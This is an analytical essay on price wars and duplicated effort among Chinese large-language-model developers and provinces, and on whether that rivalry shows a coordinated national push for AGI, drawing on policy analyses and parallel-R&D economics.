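# Price wars and duplicated effort among Chinese large-model developers, and what they show about a national AGI push

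## The companies, the state bodies and the question

Since early 2023, Chinese companies, universities and research institutes have released hundreds of competing large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The developers have cut prices against one another, and provinces and cities have put public money into projects that look much like their neighbours'. The Chinese word for this kind of competition is *neijuan*, usually translated as "involution". It describes rivals spending money and effort to compete with each other without improving the product or the industry.

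People outside China cite the same events when they argue over whether the country has a coordinated national push to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people across nearly all intellectual work. Some analysts think a government with such a push would never let so much money go into duplicated work. Others reply that the state deliberately runs or permits the competition, or that a push exists and the companies compete within it. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of what the companies sell, who owns them and which parts of the state could have steered them.

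### What the companies sell

A large language model (in China usually just "large model") is a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values, called parameters. Developers train one on specialised chips, which process a very large body of text, predict each next token (a word or part of one) and adjust the parameters to improve the predictions. After some further training, a model that predicts text well enough can write, answer questions and program.

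Much of the dispute about prices depends on the difference between training costs and running costs. A developer pays to train a model before selling it, and that cost does not depend on how many people use the model. Running the model takes chip time and electricity for every token, so that cost grows with use. A company can therefore charge more for each answer than the answer costs to produce and still lose heavily, because it is also paying to train its next model. Zhipu, a Beijing start-up, lost 2.36 billion yuan in the first half of 2025. According to Caixin's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025), the loss came from development costs, above all the cost of computing power ("compute").

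A model's design also affects its running cost. M4, which the start-up MiniMax released in early December 2026, has 2.74 trillion parameters but activates only 66 billion of them, about 2.4 per cent, for each token, according to Global Times' *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips as domestic computing advances*. MiniMax can therefore offer customers a very large model at the running cost of a much smaller one.

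Other companies reach a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send text to the model and get text back. The developer charges one price per million tokens of input and a higher price per million tokens of output, which the model has to produce token by token. For M4, MiniMax charges 5 yuan for input and 20 yuan for output. An online shop might have M4 answer 10,000 customer emails a month, with each email and the shop's standing instructions together coming to 1,500 tokens and each reply to 500. The shop would pay 75 yuan for 15 million input tokens and 100 yuan for 5 million output tokens, a monthly total of 175 yuan, or about $26.

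The usual legal and economic test of a destructive price war is whether companies are selling a service for less than it costs to provide. MiniMax charges 20 yuan per million tokens of M4 output and claims that a single Huawei Ascend 950DT chip can generate 1,589 of these tokens per second. At that pace, a chip would produce 5.7 million tokens an hour, worth 114 yuan at the list price. If each working hour costs MiniMax more than that, counting the chip's purchase or rent, electricity and idle time, the company is selling below cost, even before training costs are included. Only MiniMax knows the hourly cost, and outsiders who call a price war destructive are to some degree guessing at such figures.

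Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) points out that most of the leading Chinese models are also open, meaning that the developers publish the trained parameters and anybody with enough chips can download and run them. A customer who dislikes the developer's price can often buy access to the same model from another host, which limits what the developer can charge.

### The developers and their owners

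Four large internet companies entered the field with money from other businesses: Alibaba (online shopping and cloud computing), ByteDance (TikTok and its Chinese twin Douyin), Tencent (the messaging service WeChat) and Baidu (search). All four are private-sector companies, and all but ByteDance are listed on the stock market. They also rent out computing power for AI. *China's AI Policies*, a survey still in draft by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, ranks Alibaba first in that market in the first half of 2025, ahead of ByteDance, Huawei, Tencent and Baidu. These companies can give a model away and earn the money back on cloud rental or advertising, which a start-up with one product cannot do.

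The state has intervened in companies even when they are privately owned. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a crackdown between 2020 and 2022 in which the authorities opened antitrust investigations, imposed record fines and in some cases had state entities take board seats. Well-known companies from other parts of the technology industry have still begun developing models. *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* (Osawa, October 2026) reports that the phone maker Xiaomi, the food-delivery company Meituan and the game studio miHoYo had started building their own from scratch.

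The next group is six start-ups that the press calls the "Six Tigers". The Standard's *Stepfun, China's AI Six Tigers, finishes new US$2.5b funding round* gives the usual list: Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun, Baichuan and 01.AI. Their owners differ considerably.

Zhipu is the oldest. It came out of Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2019, and by July 2025 it had raised more than 10 billion yuan, according to Caixin's *China's Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment From Shanghai State Funds* (2025). Part of this came from local governments. Two Shanghai state investors put in 1 billion yuan that month, after state-owned investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu had already invested, as zhangxinyue (2025) reported for TMTPost. No shareholder controls the company. The founder, the chairman and their allies held almost 37 per cent in April 2025, according to Yicai's *China's Zhipu AI Takes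 First Step Toward IPO With Pre-Listing Tutoring*. Zhipu and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

StepFun has the closest ties to the state. Jiang Daxin, a former Microsoft vice president, founded it in Shanghai in April 2023, and its investors include funds of the Shanghai municipal and district governments, Tencent and the venture firm Qiming. In 2026 StepFun began unwinding its Cayman Islands legal structure. The Standard's *Chinese AI startup StepFun to unwind offshore structure* cites two people with knowledge of the move, who said a mainland structure suited the company better because so much of its backing was state capital.

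Moonshot, by contrast, is owned like an ordinary venture-funded company. Yang Zhilin, who had worked at Meta and Google, founded it in early 2023. The Straits Times' *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* lists Alibaba, Tencent and the venture firm 5Y Capital as its backers. Its last private round, in autumn 2026, valued it at about $50 billion. Two other well-known founders also started companies in 2023. Wang Xiaochuan, who had built the search engine Sogou, founded Baichuan, and the investor Kai-Fu Lee founded 01.AI.

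DeepSeek belongs to neither group. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, made his money with High-Flyer, a Hangzhou hedge fund that trades using computer models, and set up DeepSeek as an offshoot of the fund in 2023. For three years it took no outside money. Liang held nearly 90 per cent of it until June 2026, when it raised more than $7.4 billion, including about $3 billion from Liang himself, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China's most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. Most outside investors had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, with no votes and a five-year lock-up. The one exception, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*, was the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, a government-backed fund set up in early 2025, which bought its stake directly and kept its voting rights. It invested around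 $150 million, about 2 per cent of the money raised. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reported that by October DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion more, with Tencent among the backers.

Tencent holds shares in StepFun, Moonshot and DeepSeek while selling its own models, and Alibaba owns part of Moonshot, one of its stronger competitors. Rivals in this market often own shares in each other, so some new models may not be wholly separate efforts. The field is still broad. Jernite and colleagues count 15 organisations in China that have published an original model of at least 250 billion parameters since the start of 2025, against four in the United States. The comparison overstates the gap because several American developers do not publish their largest models.

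### The parts of the state

Foreign writers tend to say "Beijing" for all of the following, though they have different jobs and quite often different interests.

- The State Council is China's cabinet. In 2017 it issued the national AI plan, which set the aim of global leadership in AI by 2030.
- The National Development and Reform Commission is the planning body. It drafts the five-year plans, and since late 2022 it has had the task of fitting AI policy to the wider goals for the economy.
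- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the "industry ministry", looks after manufacturing, telecommunications and technical standards.
- The Cyberspace Administration regulates the internet and what people may read on it. It wrote the 2023 rules on chatbots and other generative AI.
- The State Administration for Market Regulation, the "market regulator", enforces competition and pricing law. In 2021 it fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices.
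- Provinces and cities run investment funds, research parks and subsidy schemes of their own.

The chain of command is strict on paper but looser in practice. The current five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, binds government bodies across the country, and Jernite and colleagues explain that every local government must draw up its own arrangements to match. But Singer and Sheehan describe fierce competition between ministries, and say that after the 2017 plan came out, provinces and cities offered competing subsidies to become national AI hubs. The cities had money for this because governments at various levels had set up an average of 238 new venture funds a year between 2013 and 2018. A central plan can therefore set off a great deal of activity that the central government did not design, and it is hard to tell from outside which activity it did design.

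### AGI and the three possibilities

"AGI" is ambiguous in English and more so in Chinese, where the usual term can also mean merely "general-purpose AI". *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (Beijing Municipal Government, 2026), which celebrates Zhipu's stock-market listing, calls the company's business "general-purpose artificial intelligence foundation models", a phrase that need not mean machines as capable as people. Counting how often the term appears in Chinese documents is therefore a poor way to measure ambition. Some people clearly do mean human-level AI. Liang told investors in May 2026 that DeepSeek wanted to do whatever would make its models more intelligent and had no interest in anything else, according to a source in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). The Brookings commentary treats Liang and Alibaba's chief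 executive, Eddie Wu, as exceptions, and finds that most Chinese developers talk less about AGI than about efficiency and getting AI into use.

The evidence on the rivalry has to be weighed against three possibilities. In a *single national project*, the state picks one or a few teams and concentrates money, chips and people on them. The usual example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. In a *state-run competition*, the state sets AGI as the goal and deliberately funds or permits several rivals to pursue it. With *no national AGI push*, companies compete for customers and investors, cities compete for growth, and the central government wants other things from AI, such as more productive factories.

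The word "deliberately" excludes a government that tries to stop a price war and fails, or that never gave it much thought, even if the competition happens to serve it well. "No national AGI push" can describe a state that still supports AI. China has had a national AI plan since 2017 and spends heavily on the technology, so heavy spending cannot settle whether there is an AGI push without some evidence of what the money is for. The three can also mix: a state might leave models to the market and still decide who gets the scarce chips.

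Duplicated effort alone is weak evidence for or against a national AGI push. A dozen companies selling near-identical models at falling prices fit badly with a single national project meant to include them. But one would expect the same under a state-run competition, and equally if there were no push at all. To tell those last two apart, one has to know who started the rivalry, whether officials intended it, what they did when prices fell, and whether money and chips went to several developers under a common aim.

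OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Baidu followed in March 2023 with a limited version of its own chatbot, Ernie Bot, and so many other companies joined in that the Chinese press spoke of a "hundred-model war". In May 2024 the leading developers began cutting their API prices steeply, and they have kept cutting them since. In June 2026, *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026) reported that they were still competing hard on price even as their models grew much larger. Over the same years, local governments built computing centres, bought stakes in start-ups and handed out compute vouchers, which repay part of what a firm spends on renting computing power. Which of the three possibilities do these events favour, and how strongly?

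## The first view: the rivalry is evidence against a national AGI push

Many foreign analysts think China has no national AGI push, and they cite the rivalry as part of the evidence. Some think China's leaders have never set out to build AGI, so nobody in Beijing had reason to stop a dozen companies from doing the same work. Others think the leaders have large ambitions for AI but too little control over companies and provinces to carry them out. These claims need separate tests, because a secret order from Xi Jinping to build AGI would disprove the first but would not show that any province had obeyed it.

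### Beijing is not trying to build AGI

In 2025 the newsletter ChinaTalk set out a detailed case about China's intent as a debate between two invented characters, a Believer who holds that China is racing the United States to AGI and a Skeptic who doubts it. The Skeptic accepts that AI has been a priority in Beijing for years but argues that the government wanted it for other purposes, such as facial recognition and factory automation. An official "AI megaproject" cost only about $300 million and ended up funding dozens of small research projects. When the industry ministry later named AGI as a focus of a funding round that also covered the Metaverse, it described data centres with 1,024 chips, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

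The Skeptic finds the same priorities in how officials treated the companies. Baidu waited months for a licence to offer Ernie Bot to the public because the Cyberspace Administration was still finishing its rules. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek met Premier Li Qiang in early 2025, reportedly to discuss that year's government work report. The report then promised wider use of large models, along with AI-enabled phones and computers. The Skeptic concludes that if Liang went to argue for AGI, he did not succeed.

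The Believer's best evidence is the Bank of China's January 2025 promise of 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) over five years to support AI. The Skeptic notes that this comes to $28 billion a year, compared with the $100 billion a year planned for Stargate, an American data-centre programme built around OpenAI. The Chinese money also had to cover robotics, biomanufacturing, new materials and the "low-altitude economy" of drones and other low-flying aircraft.

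China added an estimated 1 million or more AI chips in 2024, in theory enough for several clusters of 100,000, but they went into many smaller clusters and a good number sat underused. The Skeptic argues that if anyone with power over those chips had thought AGI was near, they would have pooled them. The Believer blames American export controls and says Chinese companies would build big clusters if they had the chips. Brookings partly supports the Believer, naming the controls and smaller budgets as reasons why Chinese companies can hardly compete with American ones on compute. But a shortage explains only why China has fewer chips, not why they were scattered, since a country short of chips has more to gain from pooling them than a country with plenty.

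ChinaTalk sided with the Skeptic, most firmly on government policy. It found no clear evidence that senior officials expected AGI soon and no effort to centralise resources. It also thought the question was badly framed, because "China" covers both founders such as Liang, who dream of AGI, and officials, who want practical results. Some of the evidence is now out of date. In early 2025 the Skeptic could say that, leaving aside DeepSeek, no major start-up was worth more than $3.3 billion, but by autumn 2026 Moonshot was worth many times that. ChinaTalk said it could signal a change if the government or major investors began "radically centralizing resources" and also changed their tone in public.

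Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who works on AI risk, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, reached the same conclusion that September in The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*. They rely less on budgets than on what Chinese leaders appear to want. They write that most influential policy advisers in China regard today's AI as a promising but probably inadequate step towards AGI, and that the leadership has not made AGI a national target. Instead, they say, it wants widespread use of AI to help move the economy away from low-cost exports. After Zhipu and DeepSeek released strong models in 2024, the government responded by promoting their use through the AI+ Initiative, a programme for bringing AI into other industries. The two saw no sign of major investment in a Manhattan-type project. They also cited an April 2025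 law promising private companies better protection, which they took as a sign that the state was loosening its control.

The official record of that period fits this view. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group, held a study session on AI. The official summary mentioned neither AGI nor superintelligence, as Helen Toner of Georgetown University noted in DigiChina's *Forum*, a round-up of expert comment from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy.

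If the companies are not competing for AGI, their heavy spending on models needs another explanation. Brookings argues that they are racing to make models cheaper to run, win users around the world and build AI into cars, phones and robots. DeepSeek's V3.2, for example, nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 on difficult reasoning, probably with far less compute. Free models and price cuts make sense in this race because the companies are competing for customers. On Brookings' account, the Chinese state does coordinate, but to promote the adoption of AI. It subsidises the use of AI in manufacturing and made "embodied AI", meaning robots and self-driving vehicles, a target industry in the current five-year plan.

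In *Does China care about AGI?*, Kyle Chan (2026), who writes the newsletter High Capacity, argues that a government sprinting towards AGI would have let in as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as it could get, taken over the data centres of companies like Alibaba and Tencent, and stopped developers from publishing their best models. In February 2026, Beijing was instead restricting H200 imports to protect Chinese chipmakers, leaving the data centres with their owners and encouraging open models. Chan thinks officials see AI as they saw the internet, as a technology that nobody "wins" and that rewards whoever uses it best.

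Part of this picture has since changed. The five-year plan of March 2026 calls for exploring routes to AGI, and Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) describes it as the first consequential national policy document to mention the term. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (2026), thinks the plan makes it harder to maintain that China sees AI only as an economic engine, though she still calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled" and notes that the plan's executive summary does not mention AGI. In September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, defended a fast pace of development in an article covered by Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026), and officials were calling AI the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States. Two months later the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that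 an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) concedes that some readers may take the warning as the journal's own opinion. Even so, the official tone has changed since ChinaTalk described it in early 2025.

One of Chan's three signs may be changing too. In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) expects that China's most powerful models will stop being free to download. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's July 2026 speech at the World AI Conference also mentioned press reports of possible restrictions, but could not tell whether the motive was safety concerns or a wish to protect Chinese technology. Only the second motive would count for Chan's purposes, and developers might also stop publishing their models for commercial reasons.

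Other reporting from the same months shows little change in priorities. Chinese officials are focusing on uses of AI that they can monitor and steer, according to VandeHei (2026) in *Inside China's mind on AI*. In February 2026 Xi told businesspeople, researchers and officials to use China's ability to concentrate resources on major undertakings. But the leadership is putting immediate applications ahead of AGI, according to the New York Times report of his remarks, which the Greek news site enikos.gr relayed in *Σι Τζινπίνγκ*.

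The 2026 releases of Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.2 led a contributor to The Wire China to call the whole "not AGI-pilled" reading a misconception. The models are good evidence of what the two companies want, but the Skeptic had already granted that some start-ups were ambitious. The evidence still supports a narrower claim than the one from 2025: China's leaders are now interested in AGI, but they rank it below putting AI to work.

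### Beijing has aims but cannot impose order

In *Forged in a Knife Fight*, Lin (2026) argues that market forces have driven China's progress in AI at least as much as deliberate industrial policy has, and that Beijing is struggling to bring order to some 5,100 AI companies and many conflicting incentives. He accepts that Beijing is ambitious, citing the 2017 plan and the current five-year plan, which tells Party bodies to take "extraordinary measures" for technological self-reliance. Washington, he writes, has concluded from such documents that China's progress is the product of industrial policy.

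Lin finds involution in pricing, hiring and provincial investment. ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99 per cent in May 2024, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. Two years later DeepSeek made a 75 per cent price cut on its V4-Pro model permanent, and Lin expected rivals to retaliate. Companies also hire away each other's researchers instead of training new ones. More than 30 provincial governments are backing their own favoured companies, and some invest in companies based elsewhere, as Zhipu's local-government backers did. Anhui's development plan for AI gives competition with other regions as the reason for investing, and does not cite national security or instructions from Beijing.

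Of the three kinds of rivalry, competition between provinces is the strongest evidence that Beijing lacks control, because provincial governments are part of the state. If Anhui spends public money to keep up with its neighbours while the central government wants it spent on something else, the chain of command has failed. ByteDance is a private company, so its price cuts show a failure of state control only if the state wanted prices to stay up. Similarly, a researcher's move from DeepSeek to Tencent shows such a failure only if the state wanted the researcher to stay. Lin concedes that Beijing's policies helped to shape all three kinds of rivalry, which leaves open how much of the provinces' behaviour defies the centre.

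Chinese policymakers from Xi down have criticised involution, though they were talking about Chinese business in general (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The columnist Catherine Thorbecke thinks domestic competition drives Chinese AI more than industrial policy does, and compares it with earlier scrambles in electric vehicles, food delivery and solar panels. Those comparisons support Lin's view, because they suggest that a price war among model developers needs no explanation specific to AI.

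### The argument in premises

Set out step by step, the argument from rivalry runs as follows.

1. A state making a coordinated push for AGI would concentrate money, chips and people on it.
2. In China, many rival companies and provinces each hold a share of the money, chips and people.
3. Therefore China is not making a coordinated push for AGI.

ChinaTalk's Skeptic needs both premises. The scattered chips support the claim of dispersal, and the remark that a true believer would have pooled them restates the claim about concentration. Chan relies mostly on the claim about concentration. He works out what a racing government would do and finds that Beijing is not doing it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke use that claim once, when they cite the missing Manhattan-type project, but otherwise argue directly from what the leadership wants. Brookings needs neither premise, because it argues that the companies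 and the government are aiming at something else. Lin supplies much of the evidence for dispersal, but uses it to show that state and market often pull in different directions, which is a weaker conclusion than the absence of a push.

If "coordinated push" means a single national project, the first premise is true almost by definition, and the argument works against any project that includes the leading companies. It doesn't rule out a small secret project, which would need only some of the country's chips and could run while everyone else competed on price. Chan replies that a government hiding such a project would probably stop its companies from talking about AGI, and Beijing lets them talk. This point is reasonable but not strong, since open talk by private companies might also help hide the project.

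The first premise is false if the push is a state-run competition, because the state then spreads its resources on purpose. Even the Manhattan Project funded several methods of producing bomb material at once, because nobody knew which would work.

Analysts who argue from intent would probably reply that a state-run competition requires a state that has made AGI its goal, and that Beijing has set goals for adoption instead. This is a good answer, but it rests on speeches, plans and budgets rather than on the rivalry. It has also become weaker since the five-year plan of March 2026, which put AGI into national policy, though only as something to explore. Official vocabulary may be a poor guide to intent in any case. Qian gives the example of the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory that built a system to feed its own results back into training. American developers would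 call this a step towards self-improving AI, but the institute described it in the language of the AI+ Initiative.

Lin's argument has a different problem, because everything he describes could happen during a national push that the state is carrying out badly. If Beijing ordered the provinces to pool their money behind two or three developers, but each province kept funding its own, the result would look like the China of his essay and still be a national push. Lin could accept this without giving up much, since he is disputing the American belief that Chinese companies simply carry out Beijing's plans, and a push that nobody obeyed would support his point.

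He would have more trouble with the evidence that Beijing gets its way when it tries. After the United States relaxed its controls on the H200, Beijing limited imports of the chip to help Chinese chipmakers, even though Chinese model developers were short of compute. Baidu did not release Ernie Bot to the public until it had a licence. Chan and ChinaTalk's Skeptic cite these cases to show that Beijing is in no hurry to reach AGI, but they also show that the state can control which chips enter the country and which chatbots reach the public. If so, Beijing may have failed to stop the price cuts more because it cared little about them than because it was weak.

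## The second view: the state lets firms and provinces compete on purpose

Another possible reason Beijing left the price cuts alone is that it wanted them. On this view, the central government sets the goals, companies and provinces compete over how to reach them, and officials accept that this duplicates some work.

### Central goals, local rivals

*National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* (Gregory and Hammond, *American Affairs*, 2026) gives the fullest recent version of this view. It begins with a disagreement inside China over what advanced AI will require. The chief executives of Moonshot and Zhipu say they intend to reach AGI by scaling, or training ever larger language models on more data and chips. Supporters of "embodied AI" think machines will have to learn by acting in the physical world. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI, compared AI to electricity in a 2018 book. He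 expected most of the gains to go to people who found uses for it, and put AGI decades or centuries away.

Gregory and Hammond think Beijing is supporting several of these ideas at once. Nobody has yet seen what Chinese policy would look like if the leadership backed only one.

On this view, the central government steers through money, infrastructure and standards, and leaves the details to local officials. A province that wants capital from the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which bought into DeepSeek, usually has to add money of its own, and its officials then need results to show. The State Council's AI+ plan of August 2025 set AI adoption targets of 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030 in six areas. The industry ministry wants three to five general-purpose industrial models at work in factories by 2027. Officials who deliver visible achievements in a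 favoured sector during their term win promotion, so other provinces soon copy a policy that succeeds in one. Compute vouchers spread in this way after the planning commission encouraged them in December 2023.

Some provinces have found a niche instead. Guizhou, a poor and mountainous province in the south-west, has no leading model developer but hosts more than fifty data centres, helped by cheap hydropower and a mild climate. Gregory and Hammond write that such provinces found their roles without instructions from Beijing. Yet they write that Eastern Data, Western Computing, a 2022 programme that sends computing work from the coast to western data centres, forces Guizhou and other western provinces to specialise. Whether Beijing designed even the distribution of data centres depends on whether the programme or Guizhou's natural advantages brought them there.

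In July 2025 Xi Jinping complained about provinces copying one another. He named AI, computing power and electric cars and asked, "Do all provinces in the country have to develop industries in these directions?" A leader who wanted provinces to compete, and had hoped they would try different things, seems more likely to say this than one who had planned for them all to build the same thing.

Gregory and Hammond argue at length that the state runs the AI competition deliberately, but they do not argue that its goal is AGI. Some of the competitors want AGI, but the leadership their essay describes mostly wants AI in factories and offices and has not settled whether large language models lead to AGI at all.

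Colville makes a stronger claim about the companies in *Hundred Model War*, an entry in the China Media Project's dictionary of Chinese political terms, writing that the battle between models is "carefully coordinated and encouraged by the state". His evidence for encouragement is good. State media promoted the phrase "hundred-model war" from 2023, and in October 2023 the Party-owned Global Times presented the creation of hundreds of models as a way to build the country's AI infrastructure. An entrepreneur also told the news outlet Initium Media that companies felt they would look inactive if they did not join in.

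He offers no comparable evidence of coordination, such as someone assigning models to companies or dividing up the work. He traces the rush to the success of ChatGPT, says that loose regulation let many companies enter, and finds entrepreneurs using the phrase in March 2023. Many of the models resembled ChatGPT and one another, and Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, complained in July 2024 that the contest had wasted a great deal of computing power. Officials who applaud a race that others started are encouraging it, but they may not have planned it.

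### Why provincial officials build the same things

The political economy behind Gregory and Hammond's essay predates large language models. Xu (2011), in *The Fundamental Institutions of China's Reforms and Development*, calls the Chinese system "regionally decentralised authoritarianism", in which the central government controls officials' careers and the regions run most of the economy. In the early 2000s local governments did about 70 per cent of China's public spending, compared with 46 per cent in the United States, a federal country. But the Communist Party chooses China's provincial governors, who cannot pick their successors or their own next posts, whereas American voters elect their state governors.

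Each level of government sets targets for the level below it. Township leaders sign contracts with their county, and their bonuses and political rewards depend on economic targets such as tax revenue. In one county that researchers visited, the leaders of the three top-ranked townships each year won the title of "advanced leader", which improved their chances of promotion, and officials in the bottom 5 per cent were disgraced. Xu compares this system to a tournament in which regions compete for rankings and officials for careers.

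Some statistical evidence supports him. Li and Zhou (2005), in *Political turnover and economic performance*, studied the careers of China's top provincial leaders between 1979 and 1995. Leaders whose provinces had stronger economic performance were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their jobs. But the tournament theory also requires that local leaders know of this link and work harder because of it. A later article, *Does Performance Competition Impact China's Leadership Behaviour*, treats this as a hypothesis to re-examine. Other scholars attribute promotions to membership of political factions.

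The part of Xu's theory that best fits deliberate competition is its account of local experiments. Local governments may decide for themselves where Beijing has no explicit policy, though Beijing keeps the power to step in. In the late 1970s the leaders of Sichuan and Anhui let some villages try land reform while national policy still forbade changes to collective farming. Xi Zhongxun, the father of Xi Jinping, proposed special economic zones in Guangdong against the wishes of some central leaders. When the experiments worked, Beijing adopted them nationally and promoted the people behind them. A central government with this history might well let thirty provinces try to develop AI and wait to see which succeed.

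But the same history weakens the claim that Beijing made a special decision about AI. When the reforms began, some 300 counties had their own steel plants, and more than twenty provinces had state firms making cars or tractors. Chinese provinces were duplicating one another's industries long before anyone could have intended it as a route to AGI. Xu describes the incomplete delegation of power to the regions as "partly a result of compromises and partly a design". Because the theory explains steel plants in the 1970s and language models in the 2020s equally well, it describes how China is governed in general and doesn't show what Beijing wants from language models.

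The incentives also discourage the kind of variety that would help AGI research. Provincial governors stay in one province for a little under four years on average, which is long enough to open a data centre but short for a risky research project that may take a decade. The Party moves successful officials between provinces partly so that they will reproduce what worked in the last one. This is a sensible way to spread a good land policy, but a poor way to explore unknown routes to AGI because it makes the provinces more alike.

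Xu says that regional competition can also become a "race to the bottom", and that officials neglect tasks that nobody measures. His theory is about officials, so it cannot explain why ByteDance, whose managers do not depend on the Party for promotion, cut its prices. It is also unclear how much of the system survives. According to a profile by the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Xu predicted that regional competition would solve the incentive problem only for a time. A later book by Xu (2025) has a chapter called "The Rise and Fall of Regionally Decentralized Authoritarianism". If the system has fallen, writers who use it to explain the rivalry of 2026 have to show which parts still work.

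### Contests that the state does run

Chinese ministries and cities deliberately hold competitions. In the usual form, *jiebang guashuai* (roughly "take down the notice and take command"), a government body publishes a list of technical tasks, and any qualified team may bid for one. The industry ministry's *关于组织开展2023年未来产业创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知* (2023) opened such a contest in four fields, including AGI. Companies, universities and institutes could bid in groups of up to five. Each of the 31 provincial-level governments could in principle recommend 15 projects per field, so together they could put forward 465 for AGI, not counting extra places for selected cities and state firms.

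This is the funding round that ChinaTalk's Skeptic mocked for its 1,024-chip clusters. The ministry's task list for AGI has twelve items, from training chips and data sets to language models, image models and uses in factories and hospitals. The language-model team had to reach an advanced world standard in both Chinese and English by 2025 and do very well on more than thirty benchmarks. That is a serious target for a product, but the list reads as a plan for building an industry, with AGI as the name of the field. None of the items requires a system that matches people across most intellectual work.

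The contests have rules that the wider rivalry lacks. In November 2025 MIIT's *关于开展2025年人工智能产业及赋能新型工业化创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知* (2025) announced another round. The ministry shortlists teams, gives them up to two years, and then hires an outside body to test the results and pick the winners. It asks the provinces to support the teams with money and customers, much as Gregory and Hammond would predict. The main headings of the 2025 round are the foundations of the AI industry, AI in manufacturing, smart products and shared technical support, and they do not include AGI, which was a named field two years earlier.

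Shanghai has come closer to holding a competition for AGI. In April 2025 the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization invited local teams, in *关于开展2025年新一代通用人工智能创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知* (2025), to work on "new-generation" AGI along five lines: robots and other embodied systems, AI for science, spatial understanding, groups of cooperating agents, and models that imitate the brain. Teams have two years to deliver, and the city then evaluates them and chooses the winners. The organisers say the brain-inspired line is meant to address current AI's high energy use and its tendency to forget old skills when it learns new ones.

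However, this is a city's contest, and the city promises money only to especially good projects. The Chinese term for AGI is also as ambiguous here as elsewhere. Most importantly, none of the five lines covers general language models sold by the token, the market in which ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek compete. Officials can specify a task, a deadline and a test when they want a competition, but no public document of this kind covers the price war.

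### Why a planner might pay for duplication

If nobody knows which approach will work, a planner may do better to fund several than only one. Nelson (1959) studied this problem in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, written at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. He found that parallel projects made most sense when the technical advance was large, when it was unclear which design would prove best, and when prototypes were cheap compared with the whole system.

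Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, retells Nelson's example from the version published in 1961. The Air Force wants a new fighter. Building and flying a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. The design has a 0.4 chance of proving good, in which case finishing it takes another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise, finishing it takes $100 million and 50 months. With one prototype, the average total is $90 million and 58 months. With two built in parallel, the chance that at least one is good rises to 0.64, and the average falls to $88 million and 50.8 months. If every month of delay costs the Air Force $1 million, three prototypes are best. Nelson concluded that people should be slow to condemn independent and competing efforts as waste.

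The same reasoning gives a simple formula for research routes. Let each route succeed with probability *p*, and let the routes be independent, so that the failure of one makes the failure of another no more likely. The chance that all *n* fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.2 and five routes, this is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67. Funding five teams instead of one more than triples the planner's chance of success.

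Most of the gain from having five teams depends on their attempts being independent. If all five copy one recipe, they succeed or fail together, and the chance that at least one succeeds stays near 0.2. If they follow only two recipes between them, the chance is 1 − 0.8², or 0.36. Five companies that train chatbots in nearly the same way on nearly the same text therefore give the planner little protection against a mistake in the recipe.

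Splitting chips among too many teams can lower the chance of reaching AGI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a planner has 100,000 chips and that no route works with fewer than 40,000. One team with all the chips has a 0.2 chance of success. With two teams on different routes and 50,000 chips each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.36. Five teams with 20,000 each have no chance. The scattered Chinese clusters that ChinaTalk's Skeptic described are therefore a problem for the idea of a planned AGI competition, unless the planner believes that small clusters can produce AGI.

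The formula can also be used to decide when to stop adding routes. The fifth route raises the chance of success by about 8 percentage points, and the twentieth by less than half a point. If each route had only a 2 per cent chance, a hundred would be worth having, since together they would have about an 87 per cent chance of success, but again only if they were all different. In Nelson's example, the Air Force pays for several prototypes and then finishes one aircraft. DuPont did something similar in the 1930s, when its chemists made 81 compounds in the search that led to nylon and continued work on five.

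The Manhattan Project is the best-known case of a government paying for parallel routes. Scherer recounts that American officials first supported five ways of making bomb material, each expected in May 1942 to cost about $100 million. Experts changed their ranking of the five several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 they rated gaseous diffusion and centrifuges highest, but the centrifuge plant was cancelled less than a year later. Gaseous diffusion, combined with electromagnetic separation, produced the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. Four of the five methods reached production, and the project completed two bomb designs, one using uranium and the other plutonium.

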